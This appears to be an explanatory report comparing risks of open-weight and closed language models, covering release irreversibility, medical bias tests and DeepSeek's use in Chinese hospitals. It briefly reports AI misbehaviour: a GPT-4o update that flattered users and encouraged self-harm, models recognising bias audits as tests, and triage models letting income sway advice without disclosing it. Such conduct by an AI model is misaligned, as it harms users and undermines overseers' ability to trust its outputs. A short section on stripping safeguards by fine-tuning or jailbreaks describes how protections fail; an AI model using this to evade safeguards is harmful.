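# Risks and biases of open-weight and closed large language models in healthcare, finance and software

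## Open-weight and closed models, and how their risks can be compared

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Programmers use these models to write code, hospitals are building them into documentation and triage tools, and researchers are testing them on job applications and credit files.

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. Larger models have hundreds of billions of them, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to it. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights online for anyone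 to download. Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, and so are most of the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models.

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether publishing weights makes AI more dangerous. The question is hard partly because an open-weight model can give a harmful answer for reasons that apply equally to closed models, such as its training data, its developer's choices, or a hospital or bank using it for a task it was unfit for.

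### Degrees of openness

Models range from secret to fully public, with several stages in between. The table follows the scale in the government-sponsored *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). One of the examples in the last row comes from *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds open models.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Where the model runs | Example |
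|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Developer's servers | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app | Provider's servers | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Provider's servers | Claude 4 |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also train the model further on their own examples | Provider's servers | GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Any suitable computer | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
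| Open-source | Also study the training data and code, and rebuild the model | Any suitable computer | BLOOM (with limits on use), OLMo |

Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what the developer has shared. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable "open" releases, and none includes the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The finding is easier to believe because Mozilla campaigns for open source and would have liked a better score. With the weights alone, a hospital can test a model for bias between two groups of patients, but it will struggle to trace any bias to the training text that caused it.

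Licences add further conditions. Lambert notes that DeepSeek publishes its models under the permissive MIT licence, while the Kimi K3 licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million. Courts have hardly tested such terms. Licences mainly restrain companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and do little to stop other users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

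In legal terms, the provider develops or supplies a model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A deployer that uses a closed model sends its patient notes or loan files to the provider's servers, but with an open-weight model it can keep them on its own. Hospitals increasingly do this for privacy and to save money, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026). The models that deployers can run themselves are usually weaker. Mozilla puts the best open-weight model that fits on a single server ten points below the leading model on a widely used capability index, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip 23 points below.

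Many people rent access to open-weight models from a hosting company instead of downloading them. The company can log and filter requests much as the provider of a closed model does. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, eight of the ten most heavily used models in August 2026 were open-weight. Knowing that a model is open-weight is therefore not enough to tell where a particular copy runs or who monitors it.

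### What the provider and the holder of weights can do

The provider of a closed model can monitor its use, update it and withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which fixed the problem for everyone. Later that year OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people now download it more than three million times a month. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have recalled the old one.

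There is little serious dispute that open-weight release is irreversible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Some of them work for Z.AI, which publishes the open-weight GLM models, so they have no commercial reason to exaggerate the point. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, argue that the benefits of release outweigh the risks, but they also count the inability to undo it as a drawback. Websites that host weights can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere.

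One advantage of holding a model's weights is the ability to keep the model unchanged, which customers of a closed service cannot do. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) cite a test of how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognised prime numbers. Performance shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A hospital that had checked one of those models in March would have been relying on a different version by summer. OpenAI has since retired both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Someone with a stored copy of an open-weight model can repeat a test years later, provided the software and hardware also stay the same.

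Users who have the weights can also inspect the model. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and most methods for estimating the uncertainty of an answer, such as a diagnosis, need those probabilities. A fully closed model returns only text. Users can ask it for a confidence figure, but that figure may not match the probabilities the model computed.

Finally, the holder can alter the model, most often by fine-tuning, or training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to medical note-taking or to a language that large companies neglect, but it can also remove the model's refusals. A developer's corrections reach only those who choose to install them, so a deployer that stays on one version also keeps its flaws.

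### Which safeguards survive a download

Model-level safeguards, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon, are trained into the model's weights. System-level safeguards operate around a hosted model and include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and bans on abusive accounts.

Only model-level protections come with the weights. A developer can publish its filters too, but Casper and colleagues describe them as trivial for users to disable, and no developer can ban someone from a computer it does not control. OpenAI tells companies that adopt gpt-oss that they may need to rebuild the system-level protections of its hosted products themselves. It also offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that checks content against a policy written by the deployer. This helps a hospital that wants filters, but it does not prevent a criminal from running gpt-oss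 without them.

Model-level safeguards are still in place when a user downloads a model, but later fine-tuning may remove them. Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned for that purpose are already in circulation. Tse and colleagues warn that ordinary, harmless training data can also erode a model's refusals, even without the user intending it. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence may therefore weaken protections it wanted to keep, and should test the model again afterwards.

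Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data, so that a model never learns it, can make the model ten times as resistant to malicious fine-tuning as defences added later would. It may also remove some useful knowledge. The method seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge but poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language, so it is more promising for limiting knowledge about weapons than for reducing prejudice.

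Attackers can also get around the safeguards of closed models. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, can work on both open-weight and closed models. Some of the experiments that removed safeguards used the fine-tuning services that providers of closed models sell. Unlike with open-weight models, the provider of a closed model has a chance to notice the attack and respond.

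### Four kinds of harm

It helps to separate the harms, because openness bears on each of them differently. Biased decisions are those in which a person's race, sex or other group changes the outcome although the relevant facts are the same. Errors are wrong answers that could hit anyone, such as a false statement about a drug. Misuse is deliberate: somebody employs the model to defraud, to break into computers or to build a weapon. The fourth kind is loss of access or control, as when a provider cuts off a service on which a clinic depends, or when a developer can no longer correct a model that is doing damage. (Writers on AI safety often use "loss of control" for something else, an AI system that escapes human direction altogether.)

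Publishing a model does not change its weights, so a newly downloaded copy has the same biases and error rate as the developer's copy under the same settings. Openness can affect biased decisions and errors only indirectly, through what people do with the model after release, such as fine-tuning it, running it without filters, skipping updates, or examining it and finding its faults. Openness directly affects the risks of misuse and of losing access or control, because these harms depend on who can monitor the model and who can stop it.

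Misuse risk is usually judged by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If a search engine or last year's model gives a fraudster the same help, the marginal risk is small. Bengio and colleagues caution that the total risk can still grow large over a series of releases, even if each adds only a little to the one before.

### Measuring bias

The standard instrument for biased decisions is the counterfactual bias test. A researcher gives a model the same case twice, changing only the person's group, either by stating it or through a name that suggests it. Over many cases the result is a difference between two rates:

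gap = (share of cases with a recommendation for group A) − (share of the same cases with a recommendation for group B)

Suppose a researcher gives a model 200 descriptions of patients in pain, once with names common among White Americans and once with names common among Black Americans. The model recommends a strong painkiller for 120 patients with the first set of names and 112 with the second. The rates are 60% and 56%, a gap of 4 percentage points.

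How much the 4-point gap means depends on how consistently the model answers, since language models often answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose 20 of the 200 invented patients lost the painkiller when the name changed and 12 gained it, so 32 answers (16%) changed. If 15% of the answers also change when the researcher reruns the cases without changing anything, the 16% is barely above this noise floor. The 4-point gap is also weak evidence. If names had no effect and each of the 32 changes were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five.

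The noise floor can be high. Young and Matthews cite measurements on six models in which between 2.5% and 23.7% of decisions changed on an identical rerun. In their own larger study, they compared patients of four races and both sexes across 17 open-weight and closed models, and none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They caution that their estimates are precise for the models' pain ratings but much less so for opioid decisions, and that a smaller study of four open-weight models could have missed a gap of about 20 points.

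The design of the test can matter as much as the model. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent job applications, credit files and emergency cases to five models, with only the applicant's name changed. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, on an overall rate of 56%, and the margin of error included zero. When they had the models rank identical applications side by side, every comparison ended in a tie. Asked what such a task was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A tie under those conditions says little about what would happen in a real personnel office, so the researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. There the order of the list had an effect at least comparable to that of race. (Google paid for the requests to its own model, Gemini, through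 an academic programme.)

### Why "open against closed" is a poor comparison

The five models in that study also show why a simple comparison of open-weight and closed models can mislead. The three closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, and the two open-weight ones, Kimi K3 and a Qwen model, are Chinese. If the open-weight pair had done worse, the averages could not have shown whether the cause was openness, the country, the two companies' training methods or the age of the models. Headlines about open-weight models often attribute such differences to openness, though Vohra and Ravikiran do not.

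Differences in size and configuration also make open-weight and closed models harder to compare. The term "open-weight" covers both models small enough to run on a laptop and models that fill a rack of servers. Young and Matthews ran their 17 models in 24 set-ups, some of which used the same weights with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Across the set-ups, the share of answers that gave the same reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. Differences in hosting and prompt format account for some of that spread, but it is still much larger than any difference the researchers found between groups of patients. A hospital would therefore learn more from testing its own set-up than from asking whether the model is open.

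A tester who downloads an open-weight model usually examines the model alone, while a tester who queries a closed one gets the whole product, which may include hidden instructions, content filters and web search. Michaelov and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot separate the language model from the rest of such a system. If the closed product blocks more dangerous requests, the cause may be a filter that would work equally well around an open-weight model. This hardly matters to a buyer choosing between finished products, but it matters a great deal to anyone studying the effect of publishing the weights. Isolating that effect requires comparisons that hold more things fixed, such as the same model with and without filters, the same model before and after fine-tuning, or two models of similar ability from the same developer.

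### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight and closed models are hard to match on ability because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to reach a level that closed models have already reached. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures it as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model on an index that combines several tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a bank or hospital that rules out Chinese models faces a lag of about six months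 instead of three.

Averages over longer periods are slightly higher than the figure for Kimi. The research group Epoch AI found a mean lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own index of many benchmarks. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. Mozilla found a lag of about 4.4 months using the evaluation group METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete.

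All of these numbers probably make open-weight models look somewhat better than they are. Companies do not release some of their strongest closed models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capability. An open-weight model that makes more mistakes than a closed one released the same week may therefore simply perform as well as a closed model from several months earlier.

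## Emergency-care advice: bias tests on nine models

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, gave nine language models the same emergency patients with different social labels and compared the advice. The study is one of the largest counterfactual bias tests in medicine. An early version appeared online in October 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published a larger one in April 2025. Eight of the nine models in the early version had open weights, which makes the study useful for examining whether openness is linked to bias.

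### The cases and the questions

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), the early version of the study, used 500 emergency cases written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each case gave the patient's age, main complaint, history, examination findings and vital signs. Two physicians checked 200 of them, and fewer than 5% needed changes. The researchers then made 24 versions of each case, one with no social label as a control and 23 with a label such as Black, unhoused, high-income, bisexual or transgender woman. They left Claude out of the test because it had written the cases.

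Each model answered four multiple-choice questions about every version:

- Is the patient urgent or not?
- Does the patient need no further tests, basic tests, simple imaging such as an X-ray, or advanced imaging such as CT or MRI?
- Should the patient go home, stay for observation, or enter a ward or intensive care?
- Does the patient need a mental health assessment?

This produced 432,000 answers (500 × 24 × 9 × 4). The published version grew to 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million outputs, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Half of the 1,000 cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*.

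### Which advice changed

The differences were by far the largest on the mental health question. In the early version, the models recommended an assessment about 41% more often for unhoused patients and 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for the control.

One of the cases was a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was described as gay, bisexual or transgender, but not in the control version. Two physicians who reviewed such cases found no clinical reason for the assessment. However, the label "heterosexual" had the same effect in this case and in three of the other four examples in the paper, so part of the effect may come from mentioning sexuality at all.

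The published version has a more dramatic figure, but accounts differ on the baseline. The trade site TechTarget reports that the models recommended assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, describes the comparison as being with other groups of patients. The difference matters because even a modest referral rate is many times the indicated rate if physicians think that very few patients in the sample need an assessment.

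Differences on the other questions were small. Across all nine models, Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients got an urgent rating 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than the control, but only two models showed a significant difference in urgency when analyzed individually. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients. Qwen-2-72B's testing score for high-income patients was 7.4% above its score for the control.

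With 23 labels, four questions and nine models, some differences will look significant by chance. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons rises. The early version's methods section doesn't mention such a correction, which makits smallest effects doubtful. According to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, the main differences in the published version remained significant after such a correction.

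### The one closed model against the eight open-weight ones

Omar and colleagues scored each model's bias on each question. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them for each labelled group, and measured how far each average was from the control's in either direction. The score is the mean of those distances, as a percentage. In the table, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

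| Model | Weights | Urgency | Tests | Treatment | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Closed | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-2-72B (Alibaba) | Open | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 25.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B (Alibaba) | Open | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B (Google) | Open | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | Open | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Microsoft) | Open | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
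| Phi-3-medium (Microsoft) | Open | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | Open | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (Meta) | Open | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| *Average of the eight open-weight models* | | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 11.6 |

GPT-4o scored worse than the open-weight average on three of the four questions. The researchers conclude that neither the type of model nor its size affects the biases. The design cannot support a conclusion that broad, because it included only one closed model, which cannot represent all of them. The table does show that the open-weight models were not consistently more or less biased than GPT-4o.

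The first three columns may be mostly noise. The score counts distances in both directions, so random changes push it above zero even when a model has no bias. An unbiased model that changed 10% of its yes-or-no answers each time it reran the same 500 cases would have an expected score of about 1.1%, and most of the scores in those columns are close to that. The researchers ran each version of a case only once per model, so they could not measure the noise.

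The mental health scores are too large for that explanation, and they are most closely associated with the developer. Both Qwen models scored above 20%, while both Llama models and both Phi models scored below 10%. Only Google's two models had scores that were far apart. Size had no consistent effect, since the larger model scored higher in the Qwen and Gemma pairs but lower in the Llama pair.

### When a difference is bias and when it is medicine

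A counterfactual test assumes that the label should not matter. This assumption is usually easy to defend for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Two people with the same chest pain and readings need a doctor equally soon, whatever they earn. If a model sends one of them ahead, the other waits longer for a reason unrelated to illness. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) allow for cases in which the label affects how ill the patient is or what is known about them. For instance, a patient who needs an interpreter may not have been able to describe every symptom.

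Mental health is harder to judge. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and unhoused people, so a clinic could have good reasons to screen them more often, but they object to the size of the increase. An unnecessary referral takes staff time, can stigmatise the patient, and may lead a doctor to blame a physical illness on the patient's state of mind.

In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity, "all other conditions" being equal. The children differed only in sex, race, household income, or whether they lived in a city or the countryside. In half of the comparisons, both children shared a risk factor, such as too little sleep or two obese parents. The researchers typed 78 prompts into each model's public website three times, for a total of 1,638 answers.

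With the risk factor present, the models picked the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions. Six of the seven models picked the Black child over the White child in most of the six health topics. The prompt had ruled out other differences between the children, so a model that picks the Black child is treating race itself as the cause. The choice would be defensible as a guess about two strangers, because American surveys find more obesity among Black children, but much of that gap comes from differences the prompt had ruled out, such as access to healthy food. A parent who reads the model's answer may mistake it for a biological fact.

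GPT-5.3 Instant rated the risk as equal in all six Black and White comparisons. Wang and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may be declining to judge a child by race, or its training may have led it to avoid the subject even where the statistics would help a doctor. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Whether a model was open-weight or closed did not predict its choices in this test either. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has open weights, and Google's closed Gemini 3 both picked the Black child in all six topics. The open-weight GLM-4.7 did so in five. Claude and Grok, which are closed, did so in four, as did Qwen-3.5 Plus, a hosted model from a largely open-weight family. The researchers suggest that the models divide by origin instead, with Western models associating more risk with the countryside and Chinese models with the city. Qwen, a Chinese model, is an exception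 because it picked the rural child every time.

### Stomach complaints and Chinese hospitals

A second study by some of the same researchers applied the emergency test to gastroenterology. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases written by OpenAI's o1 model and reviewed by two senior specialists. Ten models answered four questions about a control version and 33 labelled versions of each case, for a total of 136,000 answers. The questions covered the type of bowel disease, further tests, endoscopy (examination with a camera) and mental health referral.

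Mental health referral again showed the clearest differences. Compared with control patients, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients, 1.50 times for Black transgender women and 1.49 times for low-income patients. If the models referred 20% of control patients, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean about 27% for the labelled group. These results remained statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant findings. The main text does not name the ten models, and the researchers did not compare them with each other, so the results cannot show whether open-weight and closed models differ.

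Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared open and closed models in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*. They tested three Chinese models on 19 published teaching cases, varying the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Each model answered every case 25 times for each of the 32 combinations of these traits, giving 45,600 answers in total. The researchers describe Qwen and Baichuan as open source and Baidu's Ernie as closed. However, they used all three through the companies' programming interfaces, and the "turbo" versions of Qwen and Baichuan they tested may differ from the downloadable ones.

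Changing the patient's background significantly altered the rank of the correct main diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases for Qwen and Baichuan, and in five for Ernie. The largest effect was in a panic attack case, where Qwen listed the correct diagnosis among its top three for 98.3% of patients with little education and 30.8% of those with a university education. The models also sent uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones, mainly because of Qwen. The researchers read this as a possible refusal of treatment that reflects how Chinese hospitals deal with patients who may be unable to pay. Unlike in the Mount Sinai study, income did not significantly affect recommendations for advanced imaging.

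Ernie, the closed model, seemed the fairest on emergency-care advice, but it was the most skewed towards men when the same researchers asked the models to invent patients for medical teaching. It made 79.2% of its patients with high blood pressure male, compared with a national figure of 42.4%. Baichuan invented no patients from ethnic minorities. A ranking based only on emergency-care advice would therefore have misled a medical school choosing a model to invent patients for teaching.

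### Newer models

The models in the emergency study date from 2024 and are now well behind the best. Later tests give mixed results on whether the problem persists. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-5 with 500 cases and 32 labels, and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

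*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the emergency study, put 100 cases of dizziness to 12 models and repeated every question ten times, for 2.04 million answers. The models referred marginalised patients for mental health care less often than the control, the opposite of the emergency study's result. The rate was 12.2 percentage points lower for Black transgender women and 7.7 points lower for homeless patients. Low-income patients got slightly more brain imaging, whereas the emergency study had found less testing. The effect of patient labels on mental health referrals is evidently large, but its direction depends on the complaint, so a hospital cannot correct for it with one general rule.

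Some of the differences favour poorer patients. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), three closed models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash) rated the urgency of identical symptoms differently depending on the patient's income. The study attributes this to an assumption that poorer patients may have no regular doctor and so need to be seen now. A nurse might reason the same way, but the models rarely mentioned income in their explanations, so a doctor reading the advice usually could not have known that income had affected it. Telling the models not to be biased did not remove the effect.

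Recent evidence of bias by race alone is weaker. Young and Matthews found no reliable differences in pain treatment, and the few differences that survived correction within a single model favoured Black patients. They reused a set of pain cases on which much older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, had treated patients differently by race and sex. They also cite a triage study, based on patients' later outcomes, in which homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use led models to change priorities harmfully, but race, language and insurance did not. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race and paid less attention to other labels, although none of these studies tested that explanation.

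### Does openness predict clinical bias?

One further triage study compares open-weight models with closed ones, and another compares open-weight models with each other.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested two closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 Nano, and three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Nemotron 3 Super. Changing only the patient's sex changed the urgency level in more than 5% of cases for all five. The 5% threshold was meant to allow for random variation, but other researchers have measured variation well above that. The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias, because random variation should affect men and women equally. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man, and Gemini did so 1.34 times as often. At least one of the other models gave the man the less urgent rating slightly more often. DeepSeek had the strongest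 bias against women, but Gemini, a closed model, was also biased against them, and not all the open-weight models were.

Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 352 real visits to a children's emergency department. They added one line of context at a time, such as the family's insurance or housing, and told the models to ignore it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B still changed its urgency rating in 16.0% of comparisons. A copy that the researchers fine-tuned on triage cases did so in 5.3%. Larger models and models with medical training did not consistently change their ratings less often.

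The two copies started from the same weights, so the gap between them shows that further training can matter more than anything a buyer could learn from the word "open". The researchers had an interest in their own model's success. Steadiness is also only part of fairness, since a model that gave every child the middle rating would score a perfect zero. The fine-tuning data also included nurses' ratings, and the researchers cite studies that found unequal treatment in such ratings.

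On present evidence, whether a model's weights are open does not help predict how biased its medical advice will be. No study here compared an open-weight and a closed model of similar ability from the same developer, so the studies could have missed a modest effect. Openness matters more once a hospital has found a bias, because the hospital can retrain and retest an open-weight model itself.

### From simulated cases to patients

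None of these studies observed a patient harmed by biased advice. Such harm would require that a hospital use the model for that decision, that the record reveal the patient's group, and that a clinician follow the advice. Mount Sinai calls its results a snapshot of AI behaviour, and its researchers plan to try models in hospitals.

Simulated cases could exaggerate bias. They are short, so a label such as "unhoused" stands out more than it would in a long record. The model must also choose from a few fixed answers, whereas an emergency doctor can ask another question or order a blood test before deciding. Tessler and colleagues found that the differences shrank when a case contained clearer diagnostic information.

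They could also understate it. Real notes reflect the attitudes of the people who wrote them, and Young and Matthews cite a triage study in which a single sentence of stigmatising language led models to recommend less aggressive treatment. One model may also serve many hospitals and repeat the same tendency in all of them, affecting more patients than a single prejudiced doctor, whose colleagues may notice the prejudice.

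For some patients, ordinary errors would be a greater danger than bias. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the five models in *EQUITRIAGE*, matched the human triage level in only 44.3% of cases. It put 1.6% of patients in the category for immediate resuscitation, compared with 16.8% in the human ratings. Even without any bias, such a model would still triage patients poorly.

Models should also be compared with the care that patients get now. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. A model with a smaller gap could make treatment fairer even if it failed a strict bias test. To find out, researchers would have to give clinicians the same labelled cases as the models, and then see what clinicians decide when they have the model's advice. None of the bias tests described here did either.

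## DeepSeek on hospital servers

Chinese hospitals installed a DeepSeek model for use with real patients while researchers were testing language models on simulated ones. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its open-weight R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 scored close to OpenAI's closed o1 model on many tests and cost far less to use. Hospitals could also run it on their own computers, so patient records did not have to leave the building.

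### How far the model spread

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. The earliest installation they found was at the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University on February 10, three weeks after the release. A month later 33 of the 100 hospitals had DeepSeek, and by late June 48 did, with 58 separate systems between them. The hospitals intended 35 of these systems to help with diagnosis, 29 with clinical documents, 28 with appointments and 23 with recommending treatments or drugs.

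National counts are rougher. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) puts the number at 300 or more hospitals by early March. The magazine *The Wire China* cites a count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May. These figures don't measure how much doctors used the model.

More recent evidence suggests that many clinicians whose hospitals had installed DeepSeek rarely used it. In *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 Chinese institutions. In total, 43% said their institution had installed DeepSeek (48% in the east and 23% in the west). Only 112 respondents, about a fifth, had ever used it to help write clinical records. Even if all 112 worked at institutions with DeepSeek, fewer than half of the respondents at those institutions had used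 it for this purpose. Some may have used it for other tasks. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional networks and online platforms, so the sample may not represent Chinese clinicians.

State media describe much heavier use of medical AI in general. According to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026), West China Hospital's own system generated more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025. A model whose development was led by doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital now runs in 46 community health centres and more than 30 other major hospitals. Xinhua (2026) reports that more than five million people had used a health service from the technology company Ant Group by mid-August. Most of these numbers come from the hospitals and companies, and none of them show how many records DeepSeek processes.

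### Who approved it, and who tested it

The hospitals largely decided for themselves to use DeepSeek, with the government's encouragement. In 2024 the National Health Commission and two other agencies published a guide to 84 uses of AI in healthcare. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the guide as a blueprint for the sector. In October 2025 the government set a target of AI-assisted diagnosis in all primary care institutions by 2030.

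Hospitals adopted DeepSeek faster than safety rules were developed. Jiang and colleagues note that China's 2023 measures on generative AI mainly cover the companies that supply the technology and place few direct duties on hospitals that install a model. They also suggest that hospitals hurried because they feared seeming outdated. R1's licence has no warranty, so a hospital that downloads the weights cannot assume DeepSeek has approved them for medical use.

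For 21 of the 58 systems, the hospital said it had tested the model before using it. Hospitals published results for 13 systems but never explained the test data or how they had calculated the scores. They named possible risks for only five. Their figures were generally higher than those in the 27 published studies that Jiang and colleagues reviewed:

| Task | Accuracy reported by hospitals | Accuracy in published studies |
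|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90–100% | 62–89% against a known answer; 76–93% when experts graded the answers |
| Treatment and drugs | 85–95% | 64–87% |
| Clinical documents | 90–97.5% | No figures |
| Patient services and education | 86–98% | 47.5–100%, including the teaching of trainees |

The two columns cover different cases, so the gap does not prove that the hospitals exaggerated. A hospital may have tested a narrow task that it had carefully prepared the model for. The published studies are also weak evidence, because half used 21 cases or fewer and none tested a system that a hospital had installed. Some hospitals may have run thorough tests without publishing them, but Jiang and colleagues doubt that many did in the few weeks available.

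Doctors soon objected. In a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua University and colleagues warned that DeepSeek's tendency to produce "plausible but factually incorrect outputs" could put patients at risk. The Star reports that they feared some clinicians would trust the model too readily, while more careful colleagues would have to check its answers under time pressure. They also worried about patients who get AI advice on their phones with no doctor to check it.

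Wong considers medical AI essential for China, but he told The Wire China that misdiagnoses could destroy trust in it and set its adoption back by years. The argument for moving quickly is that many patients already get poor care. The magazine cites a study in the small city of Luohe in which Baidu's Ernie Bot correctly diagnosed 77% of cases of asthma and unstable angina, compared with 25% for local physicians. But Ernie also ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed unsuitable drugs at alarming rates, as Chinese physicians often do.

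### One patient record, two routes

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with chest pain, and his doctor asks a language model to summarise his history and suggest possible causes. The hospital might run R1 on its own server, or it might send his record to a closed model under a contract with the provider.

In the first hospital, the record stays on the internal network. The hospital's technical staff and any contractor that maintains the system may be able to read it, but DeepSeek cannot. Every hospital in Lv and colleagues' survey that publicly disclosed its set-up used local hosting. The researchers attribute this partly to government policy and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying details from records. Chang, Xu and Wei (2025) make a similar case for local hosting in *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*. They are neurosurgeons at Peking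 Union Medical College Hospital, which runs the full-size R1 on its own machines.

In the second hospital, the record goes to the provider's servers. The contract should specify how long the provider may keep the record, whether its employees may read it and whether the provider may use it for training. The hospital has few ways to check that the provider follows these terms.

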